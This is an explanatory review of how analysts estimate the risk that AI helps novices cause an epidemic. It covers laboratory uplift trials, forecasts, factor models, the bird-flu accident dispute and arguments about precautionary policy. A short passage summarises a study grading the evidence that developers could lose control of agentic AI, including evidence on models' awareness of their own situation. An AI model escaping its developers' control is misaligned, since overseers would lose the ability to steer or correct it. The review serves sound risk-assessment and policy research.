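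In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, people with AI also did better on their first attempt. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to it about a quarter of the time.

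Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the pilot did not test what people could do alone. The published count of second attempts is inconsistent, because it adds one success to the internet group but raises that group's total from one to three. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as practice for better studies, and advise choosing tasks that almost nobody can complete unaided so that a dramatic uplift is easy to see. But when few people succeed in either group, as in Active Site's trial, a doubling is very hard to detect.

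These results can all be true because they concern different stages between a model's knowledge and finished laboratory work. The virology test measured o3 alone, answering questions that experts had written. A beginner has to think of the question, describe the problem properly and notice when the answer is wrong. Much of the benefit disappears at this stage, even in tasks done on a computer. On one test of molecular biology, the best model working alone scored 49%, while Zhang and colleagues found that novices using AI scored 25%.

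Participants in the laboratory had similar trouble. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although unhealthy cells and unfamiliar equipment are obvious things to photograph and ask about. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a tube, which a chatbot can only describe. Over the eight weeks, AI users came to think less of the models' help, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

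The baseline also differed, because a person with eight weeks and unlimited attempts can find a good deal on the internet. The AI group's early advantage may therefore have mattered less by the end. One of the computer tasks fits this explanation. When Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. This single result deserves little weight, however, because part of the instructions was accidentally left out and some models refused to answer.

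### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

Many biologists expected the main obstacle for novices to be tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only by practice. The trial seemed to confirm this. Of 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for assembling DNA, 56 appeared to have chosen correctly, but only 12 made the right product. Most of the failures seemed to happen during the lab work.

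Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reached a different conclusion in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) after reading the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many people whom the original analysis counted as correct had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. Others had the right pieces but chose the wrong method. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, so the success rate was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56). The models had often given bad advice on a problem that required no manual skill.

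If all 60 people had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have finished instead of 12, or 32% of the AI group compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, it suggests that better models could help novices without teaching them any manual skill.

The cell-growing results also suggest that inexperience is not a reliable barrier. Growing cells requires clean technique and the ability to judge cells' health by eye, which students usually learn from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it unaided. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists may therefore rely too much on inexperience to prevent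 it. Even so, more than nine in ten participants failed to complete the core tasks. They also worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials bought for them, and never had to combine the tasks into one project, so a person starting from nothing would have faced further obstacles.

### What forecasters expected

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before its results were known. The group consisted of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

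| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast implied that about 21 people in the AI group would finish, but four did. The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least. But the virologists' median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would multiply success by only 1.3, which happens to match the trial's pooled estimate for the core tasks, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists overestimated how well novices would do far more than they overestimated how much AI would help. The groups of forecasters were small, and a single trial cannot establish who forecasts such things best.

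Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. On the risk of a major outbreak caused by people, accidental or deliberate, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. A modest revision makes sense, because the trial is relevant to only part of what an outbreak would require.

The forecasters also predicted what would happen if researchers repeated the trial with newer models. Their median for the AI group was 7% in 2026, rising to 11% in 2030, and half of them predicted between 6% and 7.5% for 2026. A trial of the same size could not test so narrow a range, because with 77 people and a true rate of 7%, chance could easily produce an observed rate anywhere from about 1% to 13%. The forecasters made these predictions well before the study of the notebooks suggested that many of the failures came from bad advice, which newer models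 might correct.

### Trained users and newer models

The trial studied novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may gain more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Some past attackers had advanced scientific degrees, including members of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons and later released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995. If trained people benefit first, policymakers who wait for novices to succeed will react late.

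Novices are worth studying because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million would attempt an attack, regardless of education. A country of 300 million people would have 300 such people, but the expected number among its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would be 0.2. For the biologists to add as much danger as everyone else, their chance of success would have to be about 1,500 times as high. A gap that large is conceivable when an untrained person's chance of completing a whole attack is close to zero, so neither group can safely be ignored.

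The trial provides little evidence about trained users. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that people with more biology experience gained more from AI when growing cells, but every participant was a novice and the range of experience was narrow. No comparable laboratory trial of trained biologists appears to have been published. Such a trial would be hard to run because experts are difficult to recruit and differ greatly from one another. Researchers could reduce the effect of those differences by having each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and comparing that expert's two results.

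The models in the trial are also old. Participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only on day 28, and the laboratory closed in August 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held the participants back, and handle badly written questions better. As of early December 2026, however, nobody seems to have published a new laboratory trial measuring how much these improvements help novices.

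Newer models working alone have done well on some biology tasks and less well on others. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading models match or exceed experts on tasks combining biology with software. One model also wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA, which removes the need for manual skill where such a robot is available. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met only about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the scientists' actual decisions. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge, but a novice would struggle to provide one.

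Developers are moving their tests closer to everyday laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks built on raw experimental data, because published charts leave out the failed experiments and ambiguous images that real work involves. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes another test, which measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could carry out by itself. Such tests can track progress from one model to the next, but they do not measure uplift.

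Time is a bigger obstacle to repeating the trial than money. Righetti, in an essay for METR, puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one well-known set of biology test questions. But it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while the trial was running. Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model in between. Under this plan, a model could be in use for months before a trial showed that it needed stronger safeguards. Righetti thinks that may be tolerable when misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but not when a company has released a model that it cannot take back.

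## Estimating a likelihood that cannot be measured

A laboratory trial can measure how often novices succeed at a task, but the yearly chance of an attack also depends on how many people would try, how far they would get and whether what they released would spread. There have been too few attacks to measure these factors, so assessors estimate each one separately and multiply the results.

### Breaking a scenario into factors

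Luca Righetti did this for one scenario in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published by GovAI, a research nonprofit. The scenario is a lone attacker, or a very small group, causing an epidemic. His model has six factors:

expected deaths per year = *A* × *L* × *O* × *R* × *E* × *D*

Leaving out *D* gives the yearly probability of an epidemic. Righetti estimated the factors for people with different levels of education and rated the evidence behind each.

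| Factor | Central estimate without AI help | Righetti's rating of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *A*: people with enough money to attempt it | 150,000 biologists with doctorates, 20 million science graduates, 200 million others | High |
| *L*: share who could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, 1% and 0.1% | Low |
| *O*: share of those who would also overcome outside obstacles, such as the police | Between one-third and two-thirds | Medium |
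| *R*: share who would try in a given year | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 per million | Low |
| *E*: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Low |
| *D*: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | High |

The "high" rating for deaths is based on what scientists know about natural pandemics, because no deliberate release has ever started one. Righetti had no direct data on how long an attacker would persist, so he used histories of bomb plots and earlier biological crimes, which suggested that between 5% and 45% would keep going for a year. Forecasters put the share at about 5%. As a rough check, he also looked at how long people stick to diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions.

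The model puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15% without AI. This rises to about 1% in a hypothetical scenario in which AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helps them plan an attack. Most of the increase comes from people with ordinary degrees. In the central estimates without AI, biologists with doctorates make up just over half of the people who could make a virus and would try. That share falls to less than a tenth with AI because so many other people become able to make one.

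In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI describe a more general procedure, which they developed while modeling the risk of cyberattacks. They split a misuse scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. They separate attackers from attempts because AI could draw in new attackers or let existing ones work faster.

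Experts estimate each number alone, discuss their answers as a group, and may then revise them before the analysts combine the results. For every number, an expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. To account for AI, the researchers tie each question to a test result. They might ask how likely a criminal group would be to complete a certain stage if it had a model that could reliably solve one named coding problem but nothing harder. Repeating the question for about five problems of increasing difficulty gives a curve, which analysts can use to get a new estimate when a better model appears.

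The SaferAI team also checked whether a cybersecurity expert reviewing their estimates was approving them without scrutiny. They sent him 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. He was evidently reading carefully, though this does not prove that the other nine were right.

Splitting an attack into smaller stages makes each factor easier to estimate and to link to particular tests. But such a model leaves out routes that nobody thought to include, while an expert asked only whether a group would get in may allow for such routes without listing them. Experts who estimate small stages may also picture different attacks, so that their combined answers describe an attack that makes no sense as a whole.

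### How errors multiply

Analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the ranges for each factor into one. A computer draws one value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the products gives a range for the final estimate.

How wide that range becomes depends on whether the errors are related. Take five factors, each of which could be three times too high or three times too low. If the errors are independent, some will be high while others are low, and they partly cancel. Independent errors in a product grow with the square root of the number of factors, so the uncertainty is

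3^√5 ≈ 12

If every factor errs in the same direction, nothing cancels:

3⁵ = 243

If the best estimate is 0.1% a year and the errors are independent, the range is about 0.009% to 1.2%. If the errors all run in the same direction, the range widens to 0.0004% to 24%, which is consistent with almost any opinion on the subject.

Misuse models are prone to related errors because the experts have read the same few case histories. An expert who overestimates attackers' patience and skill will probably set several factors too high. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly likelihood without AI runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, or roughly eightfold either way, which is closer to the range expected if the errors were independent. If one misconception affects several of his factors, the range should be wider.

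Righetti's range with AI, from 0.15% to 13%, overlaps heavily with his range without it, but the ratio between the two estimates, about seven, is more reliable than either estimate alone. He uses the same chance of an epidemic taking off in both cases, so an error in that factor changes both estimates by the same proportion and does not affect the ratio. The ratio still depends on his assumptions about laboratory skill and willingness to try.

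Multiplying uncertain factors also produces a lopsided result, in which a few very high products pull up the average. In the five-factor example with independent errors, the average is about three times the middle value. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay about AI escaping human control, Bates argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole spread. But the average is the right choice when a single probability is needed, because it allows for the possibility that the true rate is high. However, it depends most on the top ends of the ranges, where there is usually the least evidence.

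### The dispute over laboratory-made flu strains

In 2014 and 2015, scientists disagreed about the risk of accidents in bird flu research, and their estimates differed by a factor of tens of millions. Agreement should have been easier than it would be for misuse, because laboratories keep some record of accidents. Virologists, including Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, had made strains of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which are used as a substitute for people in flu research. In late 2014 the American government paused new funding for such work while it considered the risks.

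Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and offered an illustrative calculation. American high-containment laboratories had reported four accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. Published models gave a chance of between 5% and 60% that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. Multiplying these gives each laboratory a yearly chance of about 0.01% to 0.1% of causing a pandemic. Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about seven billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the new strain would kill between 1% and 60% of those infected, and put the death toll at between 2 million and 1.4 billion.

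The lower figure, 2 million deaths, seems to be a slip. A 1% death rate among 24% of seven billion people is about 17 million deaths. The paper's expected toll, which starts at 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year, fits 17 million but not 2 million, so the mistake apparently did not affect it.

The estimate might be too high, because most of this research took place in laboratories with extra protections and a strain that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people. It might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years behind it included laboratories at other safety levels, which made the infection rate look lower than it was, and because the research might expand to countries with weaker standards.

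Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), started from the same accident reports and concluded that his own laboratory, where ten people had access, would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years. He reached this figure through a series of reductions, and Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to each of them in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

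| Fouchier's change | Effect on the estimate | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counted only viral infections, of which there were none, and worked out the rate per worker | About 14 times lower | Viral infections had occurred in high-containment laboratories in other countries, and laboratories under-report |
| Allowed for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times lower | No data support the number |
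| Allowed for vaccinating staff | About 3 times lower | The original accident rate already includes many vaccinated workers |
| Allowed for prompt antiviral drugs | 5 times lower | The original rate includes prompt treatment too |
| Assumed that vaccinated, treated workers give off less virus | 100 times lower | 5 to 8 times is more likely, and only if treatment comes in time |
| Assumed quarantine after any exposure | 100 times lower | No data support the number, and nobody quarantines an infection they have not noticed |
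| Assumed that ferret-adapted strains spread less well among people | 2 times lower | This contradicts the stated purpose of the research |

Together these changes lower the estimate by a factor of about 40 million. Only a factor of 14 comes from reading the accident record differently, and even that is doubtful, because a record of *n* years with no events is still compatible with a yearly rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. For 2,044 years, that limit is 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby had used. The remaining factor of about three million comes from protections whose strength Fouchier mostly had to assume. He acknowledged that nobody had exact figures for individual safety measures and called his own numbers conservative.

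More seriously, Fouchier multiplied the effects of the protections as if each would fail independently. Drugs, reduced shedding and quarantine all require somebody to notice the exposure. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff had moved dangerous material out of high containment, wrongly believing it was harmless or uncontaminated. In such a case, several protections fail at once. If this happened in only one infection out of 100, and those infections spread as easily as Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed, the chance of onward spread would be about 200 times what Fouchier calculated, even if the protections worked perfectly in the other 99 cases.

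Fouchier's argument about ferrets also weakens the case for the research's benefits. Supporters said the research would help public health officials recognise which natural strains might start a pandemic. If strains adapted to ferrets are usually mild in people, the research is safer but its warnings are less useful. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of such strains are dangerous to people. The risk would then be a quarter of their estimate, which they would still consider exceptionally high, and three out of four warnings based on the research would be about the wrong strain. They also note that Fouchier once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

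Fouchier was right that average accident rates may overstate the danger in an unusually careful laboratory, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that an impartial assessor should make some allowance for this. Their range is uncertain, since it depends on four infections and on simple models of spread. But their figures could be 100 times too high and still be hundreds of thousands of times higher than his.

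A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific was much closer to theirs. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from accidents in all such American research at 0.002% to 0.1%. Gryphon also judged the risk from deliberate misuse to be about as serious as the risk from accidents, which doubles the total.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

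A figure such as once in 33 billion years should arouse suspicion before anyone checks the factors. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of disaster if the calculation is sound. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

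Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The calculation is

(0.000000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00001

That is one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the stated risk. The report's own figure contributes almost nothing to the answer.

A 1% chance of error is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose roughly 1% to 2% of the time, even though they have obvious reasons to be careful. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors,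 largely from rounding and copying.

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into three. The background theory may be inadequate, the model may represent the situation badly, or somebody may make a mistake in the sums. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

In the flu dispute, the death toll of 2 million was apparently a minor calculation error. A fault in the model, the assumption that the protections were independent, mattered far more.

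If Fouchier's critics had only a 1% chance of being right, and the yearly risk in that case was 0.01%, the bottom of their range, the combined risk would be about one in a million per year. That is more than 30,000 times his upper limit, but a hundredth of the critics' lowest figure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to an even bolder claim about particle colliders, in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no human reasoning is reliable enough to support.

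The correction raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, because almost any alternative to an extreme estimate is less extreme. Estimates in the middle move less. If an analyst is 99% sure that an AI-assisted attack will kill thousands next year, but has a 20% chance of having reasoned badly, in which case the probability is 1%, the estimate falls to about 79%.

The formula can show that a stated risk is too extreme, but not what the risk actually is. In the one-in-a-billion example, the result depends almost entirely on the reader's guesses about how likely the argument is to be flawed and how high the risk would be if it were. If the risk in a flawed case were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would be about one in 90 million. A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions would help more, because both would have to fail for the conclusion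 to lose its support. Whether a tiny remaining chance of vast harm should govern policy is a separate question.

### Asking experts for the total

Some researchers skip the factors and ask experts for the overall probability. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the question as the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting.

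The fivefold increase resembles Righetti's sevenfold one, but the two estimates do not independently confirm each other. They share much of their evidence, because Righetti used answers from these same 46 experts and 22 forecasters to help set his factors. They also describe different events. The institute's question includes accidents and requires 100,000 deaths, while Righetti considered only lone attackers and counted epidemics with at least 10,000 deaths.

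The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about the Active Site laboratory trial. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that they thought an outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently saw laboratory skill as one obstacle among several. After they learned the trial's results and one another's forecasts, the range of their risk estimates narrowed notably. Some may have learned from the trial, but others may simply have moved towards the group, which makes a forecast look more certain without adding evidence.

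A much larger survey produced far higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which 272 experts answered questions over three rounds and saw each other's ratings and reasons between rounds. Assuming no additional safety measures, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Their estimates for weapons and cyberattacks stayed above 10% even assuming practical safety measures were in place.

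These percentages are hard to interpret because the study defined catastrophe so broadly. More than a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or damage to democracy on a civilisational scale would each qualify. An expert who expected a very expensive cyberattack could therefore give the same percentage as one who expected an engineered plague. Saeri and colleagues suspect that the thresholds were not equivalent, and describe the results as summaries of belief "rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

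The figures also look odd when combined. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks overlap, since AI help with a biological weapon could count both as misuse and as a "dangerous capability", so the panel need not have believed the total was that high. But we can't work out what total it did believe from its answers about single risks. The study is more useful for showing which dangers worry experts most than for estimating how likely any of them is.

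### Whether policymakers should use such numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard forecasts of this kind. Their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is about human extinction, but much of its reasoning also applies to misuse. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a reliable theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither method works for AI extinction, which leaves only personal judgement, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". In one forecasting tournament, AI experts spent months trying to persuade one another, but a quarter of them still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

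A good track record cannot show whose estimate is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is just as good except that she never gives a probability below 1%. With one common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster was worse. The estimates in the survey of epidemic risk are also hard to test. If one person puts the risk at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%, it would take about 190 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

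They also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a number nobody can explain is not such a reason. This applies especially to burdensome measures, such as limits on releasing open models.

The objection is weaker for misuse than for extinction, because researchers can check parts of a misuse model. Trials can measure laboratory skill, and a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cyberattacks will look wrong within a few years if losses barely change. Nobody has a similar way to check what share of people would try to start an epidemic, and Righetti's total is proportional to that share. With a factor model, the public can at least see which assumptions produced the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want forecasters to explain their process and evidence.

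Their practical conclusion is also open to challenge. They advise governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger, and to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied beneath the essay that an uncertain risk could also be high, and that policies should work in that case too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

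Analysts can reduce the false precision by publishing a range. "Between 0.02% and 1.4% a year" is much harder to mistake for a measurement than "0.15%". Some go further and use only broad bands, each covering an order of magnitude or more. A range also has to allow for mistakes in the model, but simulated ranges usually cover only uncertainty about the model's inputs. The top of Fouchier's range for a spreading infection was only twelve times the bottom, and his critics' estimate lay far outside it.

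Sensitivity analysis shows which assumptions the answer depends on by changing one factor at a time and measuring how far the total moves. In the scenario with AI help, Righetti doubled the share of people without biology doctorates who would try to make a virus. Multiplying his central values without that doubling gives a total more than 40% lower. Laboratory trials cannot test this assumption, so a research funder might learn more from studies of what draws people to such attacks. In the flu dispute, the same method shows that the total depends heavily on the two hundredfold reductions, and so on how often workers fail to notice an infection.

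Researchers can also grade the evidence without giving a probability. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, which examines the danger that developers could no longer steer an AI system. Three of them independently judged whether each of 19 studies measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole ability in question, and had results that would hold outside the experiment. They graded a study "speculative" if it had a serious failing on any of these counts. If they had mostly minor doubts, they graded its finding "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on which way the results pointed. If they had few doubts, they could grade it "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Overall, they graded loss of control as weakly plausible.

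A grade of this kind expresses confidence in the evidence and the direction it points, not a likelihood. Uuk and colleagues warn that "weakly plausible" does not mean unlikely, though readers will be tempted to take it that way. Grades also depend on the graders. For one ability, a model's awareness of its own situation, stricter scoring changed the verdict from weakly to highly implausible, while more generous scoring could make it weakly plausible.

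Nobody appears to have applied this scale to misuse, but it would suit the biological evidence, which consists of a few imperfect trials and many tests of uncertain relevance. It would help less when an official has to weigh a safeguard's drawbacks against the harm it might prevent, because that comparison needs at least a rough estimate of the likelihood. Uuk and colleagues also observe that responsible researchers cannot test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, so the evidence for those abilities may never rise above "weakly plausible", however great the danger.

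## The argument for precaution and the burden of proof

Even if the evidence about a danger never gets beyond "weakly plausible", somebody has to decide what to do about it. People who favour acting early usually appeal to the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against a grave danger before anyone has proved it real. Applied to AI and biological weapons, the argument runs as follows:

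1. An engineered epidemic would be catastrophic and hard to reverse.
2. It is more than barely possible that AI will help someone cause one.
3. The proposed precaution would make this less likely.
4. The precaution would not bring a comparable danger of its own.
5. Developers should therefore take the precaution without waiting for proof.

The argument for precaution could justify a filter that blocks a narrow set of requests without justifying a ban on releasing advanced models. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, since an epidemic spreads far beyond its first victims and nobody can undo it. People disagree about the other three premises and who has to prove them.

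### How much a precautionary rule demands

The precautionary principle grew out of environmental and health policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives asbestos as an example of what the principle's supporters want to avoid. Regulators waited for proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and by the time they had that proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

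At a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Six years later, about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and went further. They held that people should take precautions against threats of harm even when science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

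Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that a government can comply with the Rio wording while doing nothing, so long as it gives a reason other than scientific uncertainty. The Wingspread wording does require action, but it covers any harm at all and leaves open who should pay and how much precaution is enough.

Turner and Hartzell build on the work of the philosopher Neil Manson, who found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: the damage, how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage, and the remedy. Anthropic's safety policy has the same structure.

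| Version | Damage | State of knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible | Short of full certainty | Cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread, 1998 | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat whose causes science has not fully established | Precautionary measures |
| Manson's "catastrophe principle" | Catastrophic | Bare possibility | Whatever precaution someone proposes |
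| Anthropic's rule, 2025 | People with basic technical training get significant help with weapons of mass destruction | The company cannot show that the model is far enough below this level | Stronger safeguards |

### Arguments from mere possibility

Manson sets up the catastrophe principle, a version of the precautionary principle, in order to criticise it. His objection comes from an old reply to Blaise Pascal, who argued that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. The reply is that God might instead punish people who believe only out of self-interest. Similarly, any precaution might lead to a catastrophe. A filter on biology questions could stop the one researcher who would have found a cure for the next plague. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to trigger the principle, it both requires and forbids the filter.

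The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed how enormous stakes can distort a decision in *Pascal's Mugging*, a short dialogue from 2009. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to pay him back with a profit. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger keeps raising the offer until he claims magical powers and promises 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that this is true at one in 10 quadrillion, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days on average, so he hands over the wallet. Philosophers disagree about where Pascal goes wrong. One common answer is that his probability should fall as the promise grows, because the mugger can make a bigger promise just as easily.

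The danger of AI-assisted epidemics differs from Pascal's mugging. Luca Righetti's rough estimate of the probability is about 1% a year, for a hypothetical scenario in which AI helps lone attackers. That estimate would have to be about 100 trillion times too high for the true probability to be as small as the one Pascal gave the mugger's promise. The estimated death toll also comes from the record of natural pandemics, whereas the mugger invented his reward. An argument that counted trillions of future lives and then accepted any probability above zero would be much closer to the mugging.

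Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has proposed two symmetry tests for arguments that rest on mere possibility. The test of opposite effects is whether the opposite outcome is equally possible. If a new chemical might cause cancer and might just as well prevent it, neither possibility is a reason to act. The test of alternative causes is whether something else could just as well have the same effect. If nobody would take precautions against that other cause, the mere possibility of the effect is no reason to take them against this one.

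The bare claim that AI might help an attacker fails both tests. AI might also help doctors stop an epidemic. A biology degree might help an attacker too, but nobody proposes closing universities for that reason. Supporters of precaution therefore need evidence specific to AI, such as o3 outperforming expert virologists on troubleshooting questions.

It is harder to settle how much evidence is enough. Hopster notes that scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility, though they disagree about most other things. Turner and Hartzell describe the difficulty of setting a threshold for evidence. If the slightest indication is enough, everything counts as a threat, but if the rule requires strong evidence, it no longer applies when the science is uncertain, which is when people wanted to use it.

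According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Resnik counts a threat as plausible if scientific considerations such as precedent, analogy and fit with existing knowledge support it, even if the threat is very unlikely to come about. AI help with biological weapons meets that standard. Groups such as Aum Shinrikyo have tried to make these weapons, and leading models can answer many of the questions that would arise in making them. This is enough for the second premise, but the likelihood remains almost as uncertain as before.

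### Guarding against the worst case

Some philosophers have turned precaution into a decision rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule requires no probabilities, which makes it attractive when nobody has good ones, but it is absurd as a general rule. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin requires choosing the first because 6 is more than 5, even if the second has a 99% chance of yielding 15.

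Stephen Gardiner therefore confines maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the likelihoods reliably.
- The decision-makers care little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic.

Household insurance fits Gardiner's rule well, because a family pays a premium it will hardly miss to avoid ruin. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner has found the essence of precaution, arguing that a few different practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than his single rule.

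The danger of an engineered epidemic meets most of these conditions, but whether people care little about the gains they forgo depends on the precaution. AI may speed up medical research that would save many lives, so a ban on advanced models would sacrifice something people value greatly, while a narrow filter would sacrifice much less.

Hansson's example of a dying lake shows a more basic problem with using maximin here. Scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save the lake, and the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. Hansson values the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5.

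| | Only iron can save the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

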